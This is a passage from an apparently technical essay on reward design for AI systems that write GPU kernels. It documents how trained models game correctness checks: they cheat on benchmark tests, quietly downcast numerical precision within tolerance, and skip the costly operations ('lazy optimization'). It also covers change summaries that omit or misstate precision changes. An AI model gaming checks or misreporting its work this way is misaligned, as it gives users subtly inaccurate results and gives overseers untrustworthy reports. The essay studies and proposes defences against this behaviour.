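The safeguards target these shortcuts. Liu and colleagues record which Triton kernels actually run, and count a program as incorrect if none run. During training, the share of programs that cheated on KernelBench's Level 2 tasks fell from about 20% to 3%. Without the check, the model stopped improving after about 50 steps. Woo and colleagues use fixed rules and a second language model to decide whether the generated kernel does the real computation. AutoTriton, an earlier trained model, solved 94% of Level 2 tasks when scored without this check and 1% when scored with it.

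None of the shortcuts in the table changes the precision, but this is weak evidence that the models didn't downcast. A downcast kernel that stays within the tolerance counts as a success, so it normally wouldn't be listed as an exploit.

Two of Kevin's published kernels contain numerical shortcuts. One task applies GELU to numbers between −1 and 1. The reference uses the exact form, but Baronio and colleagues print a kernel that uses the tanh form and call it correct. On that range the two forms differ by at most about 0.00015, far too little to fail a check with a tolerance of 0.01. The other kernel, a layer normalization with a speedup of 9.61, keeps a running sum and a running sum of squares, so it seems to use the one-pass variance formula, which can lose every significant digit when the mean is large.

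Human programmers use both of these shortcuts, and there is no evidence that Kevin learned them during this training. The tanh form may simply be common in the code the model was trained on earlier. But kernels that use these shortcuts get the same reward as more careful kernels that run equally fast, so the reward doesn't discourage a model from using them.

Triton's default of multiplying FP32 inputs in TF32 is a clearer example of how the tolerance could affect what an agent learns. Liu and colleagues evaluate with KernelBench's official correctness test, whose FP32 tolerance has changed from 0.01 to 0.0001. The five Triton kernels that Martínez and Sorensen re-ran would pass at 0.01 but failed at 0.0001. An agent trained at 0.01 never has to notice the default, whereas one trained at 0.0001 gets no reward for such a kernel until it learns to request full FP32.

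Running more random tests barely changes this. *CUDA-L1* calls five inputs "insufficient for robust validation" and uses 1,000, which should catch more of the rare failures, such as a bug that appears on one input in a hundred. But in the matrix product above, testing 1,000 inputs instead of five would raise the largest rounding error by only about 15%, so every format in the table would still pass at nearly the same tolerance.

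### Caps, baselines and lazy kernels

Liu and colleagues cap the speedup at 3 so that timing errors can't produce huge rewards. The cap also weakens the incentive to downcast. In the table of formats, the speedups for TF32, BF16 and FP8 all exceed 3, so an agent would gain no reward by switching from TF32 to a faster format. If its kernels reached only 20% of peak speed against a baseline at full peak speed, the three formats would score 1.5, 3.0 and 5.9 before the cap. BF16 would then score higher than TF32, but FP8 would add nothing. The drawback is that genuine speedups above 3 get no extra reward either.

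A fair comparison requires a matched baseline, but matching the baseline barely changes the incentive. With a TF32 baseline, the scores in the table become 0.14 for FP32, 1 for TF32, 2 for BF16 and 4 for FP8. The order is the same as before, so at a tolerance of 0.01 the agent still learns to choose FP8. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, as Kevin's does, changing the baseline has no effect, because it only divides every reward by the same number.

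When the reward has a cap, a matched baseline can strengthen the incentive to reduce precision. Against FP32, the three coarser formats all get a reward of 3. Against TF32, they get 1, 2 and 3, so each step down in precision raises the reward again. A matched baseline corrects the reported speedup, but the limit on which formats are allowed has to come from the check.

The measured result also depends heavily on the baseline. Liu and colleagues report that 25.6% of their larger model's Level 2 kernels were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch, but only 1.9% met the same threshold against PyTorch's own compiler, which also fuses operations.

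Many of the trained models avoided optimizing the most time-consuming operations, which Liu and colleagues call lazy optimization. In one example, the generated kernel took only 0.014% of the program's GPU time, because it replaced a simple sum and left the rest to PyTorch. Adding the generated kernels' share of GPU time to the reward helped, and in another example the share reached 86%. The AMD model also learned to keep the slow convolution and fuse the faster steps around it. In training, the share of Level 2 tasks it solved rose from 13% to 60%, but Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found no large speedups.

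A model that leaves the matrix product to PyTorch never chooses the product's number format. Rewards that push agents to write expensive operations themselves therefore also let them choose the format for the operations where downcasting gives the largest speedup. This suggests that precision will matter more in training as models get better at writing whole kernels.

### Search selects for the same thing

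Most documented downcasting comes from models writing kernels for a benchmark, not from reported training runs. Examples are the precision downgrades that Lin and colleagues found in 6.4% of submissions and the Stanford convolution, which came from a search. The models' developers may have trained them on similar tasks, but we can't tell from the kernels alone whether a reward taught the models to downcast.

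Search can produce downcasting without any learning. METR's 2025 kernel study let its agent make up to 300 attempts per problem with most models and kept the fastest correct kernel. If a model downcasts in only 1% of its attempts, the chance of at least one downcast kernel in 300 is about 95%. The search will choose that kernel if it passes and is the fastest. A high rate of downcasting among the selected kernels can therefore come from a model that rarely downcasts.

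METR reported an average speedup of 1.81 with OpenAI's o3-mini and 2.01 when it took the best result from any model. Performance was still rising at 200 to 300 attempts. METR lists the absolute tolerance of 0.01 among the study's limitations. It also dropped tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01. A kernel that returns only zeros would have passed those tasks.

The study also compared its agents with PyTorch's built-in compilers and let those compilers use FP16 or BF16, which gave them some of the freedom that the tolerance gave the agents. The figures of 1.81 and 2.01, however, are relative to the original PyTorch code.

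The tolerance allowed one published solution that is inaccurate for large inputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the kernel, which has a speedup of 1.36 on a task that ends in the activation function Mish, x × tanh(ln(1 + e^x)). It replaces tanh with a ratio of two polynomials. The ratio agrees with tanh to about six digits at 1, but for large inputs it grows like x/28 instead of levelling off at 1. According to the printed formula, the error in Mish passes 0.01 at an input of about 7, and the kernel returns 22.7 instead of 20 for an input of 20. The test probably never produced values that large.

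Solutions found by search can later become training data. METR fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best solutions from all its agents, which closed most of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini on a new set of tasks. If such a collection contains kernels like the Mish one, the fine-tuned model learns to imitate them even without a reward.

### How to isolate the effect of the tolerance

Baronio and colleagues varied a different part of the reward, the bonus for correctness. When they raised it from 0.3 to 1, the model concentrated on correct kernels and explored speed less. Progress also stalled with no bonus. These results show that the size of the bonus affects training, but a larger bonus does not make the correctness check stricter.

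A direct test would train copies of one model on the same tasks with tolerances of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, and leave everything else unchanged. It would measure three things on new tasks:

- how often each copy uses a lower-precision format than the reference
- how far its outputs are from an FP64 result
- how fast its kernels are compared with a matched baseline

The researchers should also score every kernel at all three tolerances. Otherwise a change in the average speedup might only reflect which kernels passed.

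The most informative test would come after training, when the researchers would give all three copies new tasks that explicitly require FP32 arithmetic. If the copy trained at 0.01 still downcast, that would suggest it had learned a general habit of using whatever the check allows. If it followed the requirement, it would have learned only that the earlier tasks permitted lower precision.

Detecting a rise in downcasting from 5% to 10% takes about 430 independent kernels per tolerance. Kernels from one training run aren't independent, since a run can converge early on one style of solution, so the experiment would need several runs at each tolerance. Kevin's runs took multiple days on eight GPUs. If each run took three days, three runs at each of three tolerances would take about a month on one eight-GPU machine. A university group could afford that, but the result might not hold for much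 larger models.

### Other ways to reward accuracy

The reward can subtract a penalty proportional to the error instead of setting a sharp limit: R = speedup − λ × error. With the figures in the table of formats, FP8 gets the highest reward if λ is below about 4,000, BF16 up to about 37,000, TF32 up to about 250,000, and FP32 above that. The penalty gives the agent a reason to reduce error even when its kernel would already pass a sharp limit. But someone still has to choose λ, and no single value suits every task. In the softmax task, a kernel that returns all zeros has an absolute error of only 0.000004. Even with λ at 37,000, the penalty would take just 0.15 off the reward of a kernel that might appear hundreds of times faster than PyTorch. Using relative error fixes this case, but the agent may then spend time imitating the reference's rounding if the reference is the less accurate program.

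The task can set a fixed precision plan that states which formats the agent may use, and the baseline can follow the same plan. A kernel that breaks the plan gets no reward, however fast it is. This removes the reward for downcasting while still allowing new orders of summation. The plan is hard to enforce because an output test may miss a small loss of precision. A profiler could help by recording which kinds of tensor-core instructions a kernel runs, much as Liu and colleagues record which kernels run. But a strict ban on FP16 instructions would also reject the hi/lo split, and an agent may find something the plan does not cover, such as the accuracy of an exponential.

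**Separate scores for speed and accuracy.** A search can report the fastest kernel it found at each level of accuracy and let the user choose. It would report all four formats in the table, since each is the fastest at its own level. Separate scores are harder to use in training, because the algorithm eventually needs one number for each thing it adjusts. Any formula that combines the two scores again fixes how much extra speed makes up for a given loss of accuracy.

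Woo and colleagues separated the rewards differently. Their model writes a plan and then the code, and they reward the plan for speed and the code only for correctness. This worked best of the four combinations they tested. It doesn't solve the precision problem, because the plan can include switching to a smaller number format. The plan then earns a higher reward because the code runs faster, and the code still earns the full reward if its output is within the tolerance.

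The prompt could state a tolerance that varies from task to task, and the check could enforce it. An agent would then have to learn several methods and choose the right one for each tolerance. It would still use all the error it was allowed, but users who set the limit themselves would get what they asked for. This fails if the tolerance limits the wrong measure of error, as an absolute tolerance of 0.01 does for softmax.

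### Telling the agent, and asking it to tell

The simplest remedy is to state the precision rule in the prompt. Kevin's prompt contains instructions to write fast CUDA code and not to use most of PyTorch's neural-network library, but none about precision, so a model can downcast without violating the prompt.

Instructions alone may not be enough when breaking them earns more reward. Baronio and colleagues found that even their stronger model used PyTorch for convolutions, and they had to add a rule that gave such answers no reward. If the prompt already banned PyTorch functions, the model was violating that ban. This is only indirect evidence about how a model would treat a rule on number formats.

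Requiring the agent to declare changes in precision would help users even if it didn't change which kernels the agent writes. Models sometimes declare them without being asked. In the Mish kernel, Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled both its exponential and its tanh as approximations, but it didn't mention that the tanh formula fails for large inputs.

Such notes can also be wrong. In a kernel that Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab published, a comment describes the GELU as an approximation that matches PyTorch's default tanh form. The code computes the exact form, which is PyTorch's actual default. A user who relied on this comment would think the kernel less accurate than it is, but a wrong comment could just as easily lead users to overestimate a kernel's accuracy.

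Kevin's prompt asks for a short summary of the changes after each kernel. The summary receives the same reward as the kernel, so an accurate summary earns no more than one that omits a change of number format. To encourage honest summaries, the reward would have to depend on whether they are true.

Choosing the baseline from the format an agent declares could discourage honest declarations. Suppose a kernel declared as BF16 is compared with a BF16 baseline and earns a reward of 1. Without the declaration, the same kernel is compared with an FP32 baseline and earns 14.8, or nothing if an inspection catches it. Declaring BF16 then earns more on average only if inspections catch more than 93% of undeclared cases, or more than 67% if the speedup is capped at 3. It would be safer to inspect the format of every kernel and choose the baseline from the inspection. The agent would then lose no reward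 by declaring the format honestly, while a false declaration could forfeit the whole reward.
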